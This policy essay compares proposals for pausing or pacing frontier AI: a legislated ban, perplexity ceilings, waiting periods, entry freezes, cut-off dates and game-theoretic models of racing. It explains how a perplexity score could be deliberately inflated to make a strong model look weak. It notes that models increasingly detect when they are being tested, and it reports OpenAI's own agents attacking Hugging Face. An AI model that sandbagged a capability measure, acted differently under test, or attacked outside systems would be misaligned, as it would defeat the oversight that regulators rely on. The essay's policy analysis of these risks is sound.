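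The pause wouldn't apply to developers in other countries. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but it wouldn't wait for other countries to sign. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. He was responding to the announcement of 3 September, which used a broader definition. His objection to acting alone still applies to the later version, though it concerns the ban more than the pause.

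Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It was still in committee in early November. Sanders and Casar had asked Democrats to make it a top priority if they won the midterms, but the bill now faces the same obstacles as the data centre bill.

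### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggests that developers agree on common limits to how capable a model may become, measured by perplexity and other metrics. Developers would not cross a limit until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its log-perplexity is:

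*log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)*

Suppose a model reads a line of computer code and assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to the three tokens that come next. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the model's score is their average, 0.77. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities and gets a lower score. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero.

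OpenAI calculates the score on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. A model would earn each score by giving every correct token the probability shown in the third column of the table.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
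| A recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected later models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

The last row shows where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. He isn't proposing it as a limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

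A perplexity limit has a big advantage over a test of finished abilities because a developer can check the score throughout pretraining and stop before crossing the limit. The developer can often predict the score in advance too. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final score from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Unlike a FLOP limit, a perplexity limit also accounts for better pretraining methods, since a model that learns more from the same compute gets a lower score.

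The score is much harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a 400,000-byte file equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 76,000. If one company divides the file into 100,000 tokens and the other into 130,000, the first model scores 0.76 and the second scores 0.58, which makes the second appear to have gone far past the window that worries Pachocki.

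Dividing by the number of bytes solves this, because the file has the same number of bytes however a company splits it. Both models then score 0.27 bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested this measure. Microsoft could publish a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser, the program that splits the text, and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Even OpenAI's own scores may not all be comparable with one another. Zvi Mowshowitz notes a concern that they don't correct for the new tokeniser OpenAI adopted between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

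The choice of test text is a harder problem. A model trained on less code would score worse on OpenAI's code, even if it were just as good at biology. Pachocki himself says that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what they trained on. A common limit would need a broad mixture of texts, and somebody independent would have to keep them secret and replace them from time to time. Each replacement would also require retesting an old model to find where the limit lies on the new scale.

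Secrecy matters because a perplexity limit, unlike an ordinary leaderboard, gives companies a reason to make a strong model look weak. A company could, for instance, cut every probability the model gives by a tenth and spread the removed probability evenly over all possible tokens. The tokens' ranking would stay the same, so a program that always picked the most likely token would write exactly the same text. But the log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1, enough to move a model from 0.76 more than two thirds of the way back to GPT-4's score.

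An inspector could detect and reverse that trick with access to the model, but not with the score alone. In the comments on Davidmanheim's article, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though he agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known set of texts would be trivial.

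The most serious gap is that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, such as gains from step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity now tracks current progress better than it did a year ago, but a limit would give companies a strong incentive to return to post-training. A workable rule would also have to test finished models.

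The score is also a poor measure of how large an improvement is. Some of the text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the remaining error, compared with only 8% if it were zero. Pachocki expects small gains near the lowest possible score to mean large leaps in intelligence, which makes it risky to raise the ceiling in equal steps.

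The other half of the proposal is the milestone, and Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before answering. He expects the main current methods of checking whether models are safe to get worse as models improve, partly because the models will more often recognise when someone is testing them. That is a good reason to set a milestone, but "a successor" is so vague that a company that wanted to continue could declare success with the first monitor that did well on the company's own tests. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, developers would either stay at the first limit for a very long time or cross it on weak evidence.

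He also objects that companies would keep finding better methods while their models stayed under the ceiling. They could then make a sudden jump in capability when the ceiling rose, and so could anyone who stole the methods.

OpenAI gave up an advantage by publishing its scores, because competitors can now see where it stands. Microsoft has since published its own, but Anthropic prefers tests of specific abilities and may also be unable to publish comparable figures yet. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic has just sold shares to the public and is in a legally restricted quiet period until 14 December. Until other companies publish their scores on a common scale, developers can't tell who would have to stop first.

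### Making each new model wait

On 30 November, Amodei proposed that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to help build its successors. This limit does not depend on measuring how capable a model is. The fourth of his five principles for legislation, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for such "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own.

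The wait weakens a feedback loop. A better model speeds up research, which produces the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research further. During the wait, researchers have to keep using the previous model. If a new model would let them work *r* times as fast as the old one, the delay for each generation is:

*delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1/r)*

If the new model makes research only 10% faster, a 90-day wait sets research back about eight days. If it doubles the speed, the same wait sets research back 45 days. The rule therefore slows companies down more as AI contributes more to research. This calculation holds as long as each generation of models takes longer to develop than the wait.

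Suppose the next model takes 180 days to build, and each generation then makes research 1.5 times as fast. The table shows the day a company would finish each generation.

| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Day 300 | Day 305 | Day 330 |
| 4 | Day 433 | Day 447 | Day 520 |
| 6 | Day 493 | Day 516 | Day 623 |
| 8 | Day 519 | Day 552 | Day 685 |

By the eighth generation, the 90-day wait has delayed the company by about five and a half months, and the 14-day wait by about a month. With no wait, the intervals shrink so fast that, in this calculation, the company completes an unlimited number of generations before day 540. That is physically impossible, since training takes time no matter how good the researchers are, but it shows why people worry about the loop. With any fixed wait, the company can complete only a finite number of generations by any given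 date.

The 90-day wait doesn't cap capability, however. Each generation in the table is still better than the last, and the intervals between them keep shrinking. In this example, the company finishes generation 4 before generation 3 has completed its wait, because generation 2 has become fast enough to do the work alone. A legislature could prevent this by forbidding a company to train a new frontier model while its last one is still waiting. That rule would be much stricter, because it would put at least 90 days between generations.

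The simplest way around the rule is to use a model before its training ends. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, and a late copy may be almost as useful as the finished model. If the period set by the rule starts only when training ends, the law also has to forbid the use of earlier copies. A company could also describe AI research as ordinary programming. The same assistant can fix a billing system or speed up a training program, and the two tasks may look alike in the records.

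Another gap arises if a company may sell its new model during the wait, because a rival developer could use it for research straight away. The law could impose the same wait on every AI developer, but the seller would need to know what each customer was using the model for. Anthropic's own wait avoids most of these definitions because the company decides what counts as research that makes models more capable, whereas a statute would have to define it.

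The Sanders-Casar bill addresses the same danger more bluntly, since Casar wants an immediate halt to AI that can develop new AI in place of humans. A halt would clearly stop the loop, if regulators could define it. The waiting period is easier for companies to accept and gives them time to test a model before it starts writing code for the next one. How much it improves safety depends on what a company can learn in 14 or 90 days.

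### Choosing a limit

| Limit | What someone has to measure | When it binds | Main way around it | Cost to harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named model | Which of two models is stronger | Usually after training | Disputing the comparison | High for general models above the line |
| FLOP threshold | Chips, speed and time | Before training | Better methods and distillation | Low at first, higher if the threshold keeps falling |
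| Pause until a regulator exists | Whatever the law calls advanced AI | From the day the law takes effect | Moving abroad or staying just outside the definition | High, because useful models wait too |
| Perplexity limit | Prediction of a secret set of texts | During pretraining | Post-training or a deliberately bad score | Moderate, since everyone may work up to the ceiling |
| Waiting period | Dates and uses of each model | After training | Using unfinished copies or relabelling research | Low, because most uses can continue |

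FLOP are the easiest to measure, but perplexity is a better guide to what pretraining has achieved. The METR employee whose reaction Mowshowitz collected wasn't sure that perplexity was the right measure for slowing development, but considered it much better than compute alone. Stein-Perlman opposes any limits on capability. He would rather cap companies' compute use, and his second choice is a lag on deployment.

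A freeze of a year or so can combine the two measures. A regulator could use a low FLOP threshold to decide which runs need supervision, then require the developers of those runs to stop at an agreed perplexity score. Small harmless runs would be exempt. Developers of large harmless models, such as weather models, would have to report the size of their runs but could continue training. Models would still need testing after post-training, because neither number measures how much a model gains from reasoning.

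How much a freeze would set back medicine and science depends mostly on how the rule treats general models. Casar hopes that AI will bring "medical breakthroughs". Development of a specialised drug-design model could continue under a perplexity limit on general text, but a researcher who uses a general model for the same work would have to keep using the existing one. Under a waiting period, the researcher could use the new model at once if the company released it.

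A waiting period is the easiest limit to start with, and a company can adopt it immediately. It would do little to stop a race among developers who all follow it, because each would still build as fast as the rule allowed. The Sanders-Casar pause is the only one of these proposals that would legally stop every American developer, but it needs a workable definition of advanced AI to do so. Congress could define it by combining a FLOP threshold with a perplexity limit, and could lower the threshold on a fixed schedule until the new department was ready to set its own.

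## Freezing new entrants and choosing the cut-off date

Limits on training or construction restrict the leading developers, which gives them a reason to resist. A freeze on entry stops only the companies that want to join them, so legislators would probably find it the easiest freeze to pass. Fishery managers often started with one, as Canada did when it closed its list of halibut licences. How much an entry freeze would slow AI depends on how much of the growth comes from newcomers.

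### Who is expanding

Most of the growth comes from companies that are already large. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). By late October, they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. A ban on new developers at the start of 2026 would not have restricted any of this spending. Thirty newcomers would have had to spend over $10 billion each to match the increase in the four companies' budgets.

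These budgets are an imperfect measure of the race. Some of the increase reflects higher prices. Microsoft's finance chief, for example, attributes $25 billion of the company's budget to more expensive memory chips. The four companies also rent much of their capacity to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Model rankings also suggest a race among a few established companies. First place on Epoch AI's capability index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set every new high score in Epoch AI's table between August 2025 and June 2026. An entry freeze would let those three companies keep racing each other.

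Newcomers matter more over several years. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023. Two years later, xAI's Grok 4 had the same score on the index as OpenAI's o3. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That is more than any of the four companies planned to spend in 2026. A government that closed the frontier to new companies in 2020 would have kept out both Anthropic and xAI. An 18-month entry freeze would probably have little effect on who leads, but a five-year freeze could have a large effect.

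### What keeping newcomers out would achieve

A small group can agree on permanent rules more easily than a large one. Five developers form ten pairs of rivals who have to trust each other, and ten developers form 45 pairs.

A second reason to limit entry is that followers catch up quickly. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap may be wider, because *How far behind are open models*, a comparison using private tests, suggests that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. If the leaders stopped and the followers kept their pace, the followers would reach today's frontier in roughly four to eight months. An 18-month freeze that bound only the leaders could therefore end with more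 companies at the frontier than when it began.

But an entry freeze would miss most of these followers. The main open-weight developers in Epoch AI's table are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which are established Chinese companies. An American ban on new developers wouldn't bind them, and they would probably count as existing developers under an international one.

Open models also make it harder to define an entrant. A new company can download a model and improve it through post-training without doing a large pretraining run. A law that defined frontier developers by the size of their pretraining runs would miss this company. Barring every new AI company would stop thousands of harmless businesses. A regulator could instead limit a company's total training compute, counting the compute used to train any model it started from, and exempt companies that had already exceeded the limit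 by the cut-off date. Even then, a rich newcomer could buy one of the exempt companies. The number of developers would stay the same, but a reckless developer could replace a cautious one.

### The advantage it gives incumbents

Critics already suspect that safety rules serve the companies that ask for them. After Amodei's November 2026 essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that rules aimed at frontier laboratories let incumbents "close the club behind them", according to Freedom Bunker (2026). He was criticising testing requirements and waiting periods, which newcomers could in principle meet. His complaint applies much more directly to an entry freeze, which excludes them all.

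In the earlier example of a capacity race, two companies each had one data centre, split a $100 billion market and kept $40 billion apiece. If a third company entered with one data centre, each of the three would keep about $23.3 billion. Keeping the third company out is therefore worth about $16.7 billion a year to each incumbent, and a simple entry freeze gives them this benefit for free.

A government could recover some of that value by auctioning a third place. A newcomer would pay up to $23.3 billion a year for it. But the two incumbents would together lose $33.3 billion if the newcomer entered, so they could outbid it and leave the place empty. To prevent this, the government would have to exclude them from the auction or make them bid for their own places too. It should also check bidders' safeguards beforehand, since the highest bidder may not be the most careful.

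The government could also widen access without adding developers by requiring incumbents to rent a fixed share of their chips to outside companies and researchers. Total compute would stay the same, and outsiders could still build specialised products. But they would depend on their competitors for supply, so the government would need to regulate the price and the order in which customers get access.

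The simplest protection is a time limit. Incumbents' special status should expire with the freeze, and nothing they build or earn during it should count towards permanent rights. Otherwise, they could use the freeze to strengthen their claim to those rights while newcomers were kept out. Even with a time limit, incumbents would gain customers and experience that newcomers could not easily match later. An entry freeze is therefore hard to justify unless existing developers also accept limits on what they do.

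### How fishery councils announce a cut-off date

A freeze needs a date on which officials measure who holds what. If they announce a future date, companies can change their holdings before then.

American fishery councils publish control dates to deter last-minute entrants. Anything fishers do after a control date may not count when the council decides who qualifies for a permit. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Summary of Control Dates for Limiting Entry in Pacific Council Managed Fisheries* (2024) lists more than a dozen. When the council began a plan for tuna, billfish and sharks, it knew that people often rush into a fishery at this stage because they expect permits to go to those with a record of fishing. It chose 9 March 2000 as the control date, although it hadn't yet decided whether to limit entry.

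The control date has usually passed by the time the official notice appears. The government published the tuna notice on 31 May, almost three months after the control date. NOAA Fisheries, formally the National Marine Fisheries Service (2013), announced on 21 March 2013 a control date of 1 March for trawlers in the western Gulf of Alaska. Councils often choose the date of a meeting at which they discussed the problem, so anyone who follows the meetings learns of the plan at once, but too late to gain from it.

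But a control date is only a warning. The Pacific Fishery Management Council can later choose a different date or drop the idea, and even fishers who were active before the date have no guarantee of a permit. *All Control Dates* (2011), a list for fisheries in the south-eastern United States, notes that a council may rescind its dates. The Pacific council set a control date of 5 November 1999 for boats that caught groundfish without a limited-entry permit, then set another for the same group on 13 September 2006. People who ignored the first warning had nearly seven years to build up a fishing record before the second. If that happens often, fishers will reasonably stop taking control dates seriously.

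Fishery councils have sometimes kept to an early cut-off date. In December 1999 the government published entry rules for boats catching sardine, mackerel and similar fish south of Point Arena, in northern California. A boat qualified only if it had landed at least 100 tonnes between January 1993 and 5 November 1997, so nobody could qualify by starting to fish after the final rules came out.

### The race to qualify

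Suppose two AI developers each hold 100 units of compute. The government announces that next year it will divide 300 permanent units between them in proportion to their holdings:

*permanent units = 300 × own holdings ÷ total holdings*

If neither builds, each gets 150. If one builds 50 more units, it has 150 of a total of 250 and gets 180, while its rival gets 120. The rival can get back to 150 by building 50 units too. Both then get the same allocation as if neither had built, but the 100 extra units have raised total compute by half during the period when the government wanted it to stay constant.

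| What the developers do | Allocation if the cut-off date is next year | Allocation if the cut-off date has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 150 and 150 | 150 and 150 |
| Only the first builds 50 units | 180 and 120 | 150 and 150 |
| Both build 50 units | 150 and 150 | 150 and 150 |

If the cut-off date is in the past, the developers gain no permanent units by building, as long as they believe the government will keep to that date. A developer that sees an even chance of the government switching to current holdings can still expect to gain 15 permanent units by building 50. Congress could make the date more believable by writing it into the bill. American tax bills often apply from the day a member introduces them or a committee acts on them, for the same reason. Sanders's data centre bill would apply from the day it became law, so a company that expects it to pass has a reason to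 finish its data centres before then.

Even a cut-off date that everyone believes removes only the incentive to build in order to gain more rights. Companies still have reason to build because chips earn money and train models until the freeze takes effect. The government therefore has to choose one date for measuring rights and another for stopping construction. The first can be in the past, but the second can't, and companies can keep building until it arrives. At their present pace, the four largest spenders would spend another $210 billion during a three-month notice period.

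The government could refuse permanent rights to chips that a company bought during that gap. The company could use them for now but would have to switch them off or sell them when the permanent rule began. The government could not prosecute the company for buying them, because the US Constitution forbids criminal punishment for acts that were legal at the time.

The measuring date shouldn't be too far back either. Imagine that a year ago one developer held 100 units and another held 50, and that they now hold 150 and 250. If the 300 permanent units are divided in proportion to holdings, the first developer gets 200 using last year's date but 112.5 using today's. Canada's halibut board could use several years of catches because the fleet changed slowly, but most AI chips are less than a year old. A year-old date would leave out most of the chips in use and reward companies that have since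 fallen behind. The fairest choice is probably the day of the first public announcement, or the day before.

A government could avoid the problem by not basing permanent rights on what companies already hold. If it auctioned all 300 units, nobody would gain a larger share by building early. Giving each company an equal share would also prevent this, but a company might split itself into four to collect four shares. Officials would therefore still need a cut-off date for deciding which companies count as separate.

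### Stockpiling before export controls

Chinese companies have rushed to buy AI chips before a restriction. The United States limited exports of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia then designed a slower version, the A800, that complied with the rules. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's chips, partly because they feared new controls. They expected about $1 billion worth that year and the rest in 2024.

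The new controls came in October 2023 and covered the A800. The US government first gave companies 30 days before the rules took effect, then told Nvidia within a week that they applied immediately. Nvidia then needed a licence to deliver the chips due in 2024. The buyers had been right to hurry, but many of the chips they had ordered had not been delivered when the rules took effect.

They did it again with the H20, another chip that Nvidia designed for China. According to press reports, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of them in the first three months of 2025. In April the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a loss of $4.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

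Chipmakers seem to have done the same with machinery. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing equipment, made 46% of its new machine sales to China in the third quarter of 2023, up from 8% in the first, as the Netherlands tightened its export rules.

This evidence shows that buyers hurry, but not by how much. ASML attributed the jump largely to older orders it could finally fill, and Chinese technology companies would have wanted more chips in 2023 anyway, after the success of ChatGPT. American developers facing a freeze would have an even stronger motive to hurry if their holdings determined their permanent rights. However, factories can't produce many more advanced chips at a few months' notice, so a rush would probably affect who gets chips, and when, more than the world total.

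### Building moratoria and vested rights

American towns have faced the same rush when they froze construction to write a new plan, and courts have decided which projects a freeze may stop. In most states, an owner who has a valid permit and has done substantial work in good faith has a vested right to finish, even if the rules change. Washington State protects owners earlier, from the day they submit a complete application. Vested rights protect people who relied on the old rules, but they also give builders a reason to pour foundations as soon as they hear about a freeze.

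The leading case on temporary freezes concerns Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, where construction was clouding the clear water. In 1980 the two states agreed to halt large housing projects while a regional agency wrote a plan. They exempted vested rights and capped each local government's yearly permits at its 1978 number, so a local government could gain nothing by issuing extra permits just before the agreement. When the agency fell behind schedule, it stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land from August 1981 to April 1984.

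Owners of empty lots argued that the freeze had taken their property, so the Constitution entitled them to compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a 32-month freeze was not automatically a taking. Whether a government owes compensation depends on the facts, including the length of the freeze, the owner's loss and what the owner could reasonably have expected. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that automatic compensation might make officials rush their plans or give up moratoria. Without a moratorium, owners would hurry to build before officials adopted a plan. But he accepted that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

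Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented. He counted nearly six years without building, because a court had blocked the agency's plan when the freeze ended, and he thought the public should pay for a delay that long.

The ruling helps a government that wants to freeze AI construction, but the facts at Tahoe were unusually favourable to the regulator. The average owner there waited 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, and almost everyone had known since the late 1970s that restrictions were coming. A company with a half-built data centre and a delivery date for its chips has much clearer expectations and would lose much more from a freeze.

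The majority also reasoned that land regains its value when a temporary ban ends. This is true of an empty lot, but a chip that is useful for five years would lose more than half of its useful life in 32 months. A company that could not use its chips during a freeze could therefore claim a permanent loss. But American courts have usually given owners of movable goods less protection from new rules than owners of land. The majority cited an earlier decision that a ban on selling eagle feathers was not a taking, because their owners could still use them in other ways. A freeze that let companies resell their chips or use them for purposes other than AI would be easier to defend than one that left the chips worthless.

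Some owners at Tahoe did get money during the freeze. The US Forest Service bought 454 lots, at average prices of about $19,000 to $41,000 depending on the state and period. Some owners also sold their building allocations to people with less sensitive land. Buying out AI companies would cost far more. Repaying a tenth of what the four largest spenders invest in one quarter would cost $21 billion.

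### Half-built sites, ordered chips and unfinished training runs

The Pacific Fishery Management Council wanted nobody to own more than three sablefish permits, but some people already did. As a compromise, it proposed that anyone above the limit on 1 November 2000 could keep their extra permits but not acquire more. A government could likewise let a company above a new cap on AI chips keep the chips it was already running but not add any. Unfinished projects are harder to deal with, because a company can argue that they count as something it already has.

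| Unfinished on the cut-off date | Stop it | Let some of it through | Exempt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | The owner pays for an empty building | Sites past a physical milestone may open | Owners break ground early to qualify |
| Ordered chips | The buyer or maker bears the loss | New chips may only replace old ones | Deliveries may continue for years |
| Training run | The developer loses time and money | The run may continue to a registered size | Developers start or extend runs to qualify |

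For data centres, using a construction milestone as the cut-off lets the government choose how many unfinished sites to exempt. Suppose developers start one site a month and each takes 24 months to build, so 24 sites are under construction at any time. If the government exempts them all, one site will open every month for two years, which is longer than an 18-month freeze. If it exempts only those that are at least 18 months along, six sites will open in the first six months and then none. The milestone should be something an inspector can see, such as a working grid connection, because a signed contract is easier to produce in a hurry and easier to backdate.

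Sanders's data centre bill would stop even nearly complete sites. This is the quickest way to limit compute, but it invites the largest lawsuits and leaves buildings that companies will want to fill as soon as the freeze ends.

An exemption for ordered chips could defeat the freeze. At the end of September 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). It had another $152 billion of obligations, including leases that hadn't begun. The purchase commitments are more than four times Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. They aren't all for chips or data centres, but even a quarter of them would keep Alphabet building at this year's pace for over a year. Companies can also place orders that they expect to cancel, so counting orders would reward the companies that exaggerated most.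 Officials should instead count the chips that a company had installed on the cut-off date. They could let companies replace old chips with later deliveries, provided each company's total computing power didn't rise.

A training run is the easiest of these projects to stop. Developers can pause it and resume later from a saved copy without losing all their work, and they can use the chips for other things in the meantime. A pause is least disruptive before a run begins, as when Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027.

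If a government lets existing runs finish, it has to limit their size, because otherwise a company could start several the night before and keep them going for the whole freeze. It could ask developers to register the planned FLOP of each run, supported by records from before the cut-off date, and require them to stop at that number. It could also require them to store the finished model until the freeze ended. These rules would protect most of the money already spent on the run, but the company would then have a stronger model ready to release the day the freeze ended.

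## Getting rival companies and states to hold still

A developer that stops a half-finished training run will want to know that its rivals have stopped theirs. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold at their present capability or race ahead. The table shows their payoffs, with A's first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
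| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by holding and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can change the outcome. Racing gains a developer one point whatever its rival does, so holding becomes at least as good once:

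*chance of detection × penalty ≥ 1*

In the earlier example of two companies with one data centre each, a company that secretly built a second would gain $6.7 billion a year. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to be at least $13.4 billion to deter this. If they had a 10% chance, it would have to be $67 billion, which is more than the company's whole profit of $46.7 billion. Because a company can't lose more than it has, raising the fine can't fully make up for poor detection.

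A government can fine companies under its own laws, but nobody can fine the United States or China, so the usual punishment for a state is that the other side starts racing too. Suppose the payoffs in the table arrive every month of an 18-month freeze, and each side takes two months to notice a breach. A state that cheats from the first day gains one point a month for two months, then loses two points a month for the remaining 16. If it waits until two months are left, it gains two points and loses nothing. Under these assumptions, a state gains overall if it starts cheating in the last three months. It may also gain by starting earlier if it keeps its technical lead after being caught, or if each side expects the other to cheat near the end.

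Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the racer would also suffer from any catastrophe it caused. Each developer then prefers to hold if the other holds, and neither needs the threat of a fine. But each would still race if it expected the other to race, so each needs assurance that the other will hold. If A thinks B will hold with probability *q*, holding is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 1 + *q*. A should therefore hold if *q* is greater than one half.

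Assurance that others will pause is not enough if developers disagree about the danger. If racing while the other pauses is worth 4 to A and 2 to B, A will race, and B will race because it expects A to. Penalties are therefore necessary if even one important developer considers the risks overblown.

### Which game AI developers are in

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early formal model of the problem. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster if the team took few precautions. Disaster is more likely with more teams and with greater enmity, which is how much each team minds a rival winning. Both effects are stronger when skipping precautions matters more to the result than skill.

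Information also makes the race more dangerous in this model. A team that knows a rival is just behind takes fewer precautions in order to stay ahead. However, a freeze depends on teams stopping when they see rivals stop, which can't happen in the model because each team chooses its precautions only once.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other. Each advances until it chooses to stop for good, and progress at the frontier brings a risk of a disaster that ends all profits. A firm compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with how fast the risk accumulates. If another year of progress would add 20% to its future profits and carried a 5% chance of disaster, it would continue whatever its rival did. If the chance were 30%, it would prefer to stop, but only if its rival stopped too, because stopping alone would reduce its profits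 while leaving it exposed to a disaster caused by the rival. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if they think the risk is low and in an assurance game if they think it is high.

Even worried firms can end up racing until disaster comes if they take too long to learn that a rival has stopped. When they can detect this quickly, they always stop eventually, though each would prefer its rival to stop first.

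Trust between firms also matters. *Racing to Ruin* allows for a rival that will never stop. If firms think this is quite likely, they always race. If they think it very unlikely, they almost always stop. In between, either outcome is possible, and somewhat faster detection can even make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. This incentive to wait is a good argument for a common start date.

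In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. They are in danger whenever the leading AI model is ahead of what safety research can handle. Greater danger and faster safety research both make restraint easier to sustain, but firms can hide progress until they release a model, and the longer they can hide it, the more they gain by breaking a pause. This result appears to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, but a freeze could be designed to fit both findings because an inspector could confirm that every company was below an agreed limit without publishing how close each one was.

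*To regulate or not* (2019) models AI development as a race through a series of development steps, in which developers who ignore safety move faster. If few steps remain, such a developer can finish before it suffers the consequences of the risks it took. A freeze may therefore be hardest to keep when developers believe they are close to a decisive advance, as several now do.

People may also race for reasons that none of these payoffs capture. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Unsafe choices added to a risk that was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind helped explain unsafe choices, but attitudes to risk alone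 did not account for them. The risk fell only on the participant who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm people who had been careful.

The heads of two leading laboratories have described an assurance game, in which each would stop if it were sure the others would too. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would also pause, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make while nobody expects all the competitors to stop. They are still worth testing, because a government that believed them would put more effort into verification and less into punishment.

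### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

Both companies have since held back some of their work without waiting for anybody else.

| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Pretraining of its next frontier model |
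| For how long | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | 20 September to 1 October | At least six weeks, until January |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Attempts by AI agents to break the company's defences | Smaller-scale research and sales of current models |

OpenAI's first pause came after its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold then, while smaller runs tested the safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so a rival that skips it can do more with the same chips.

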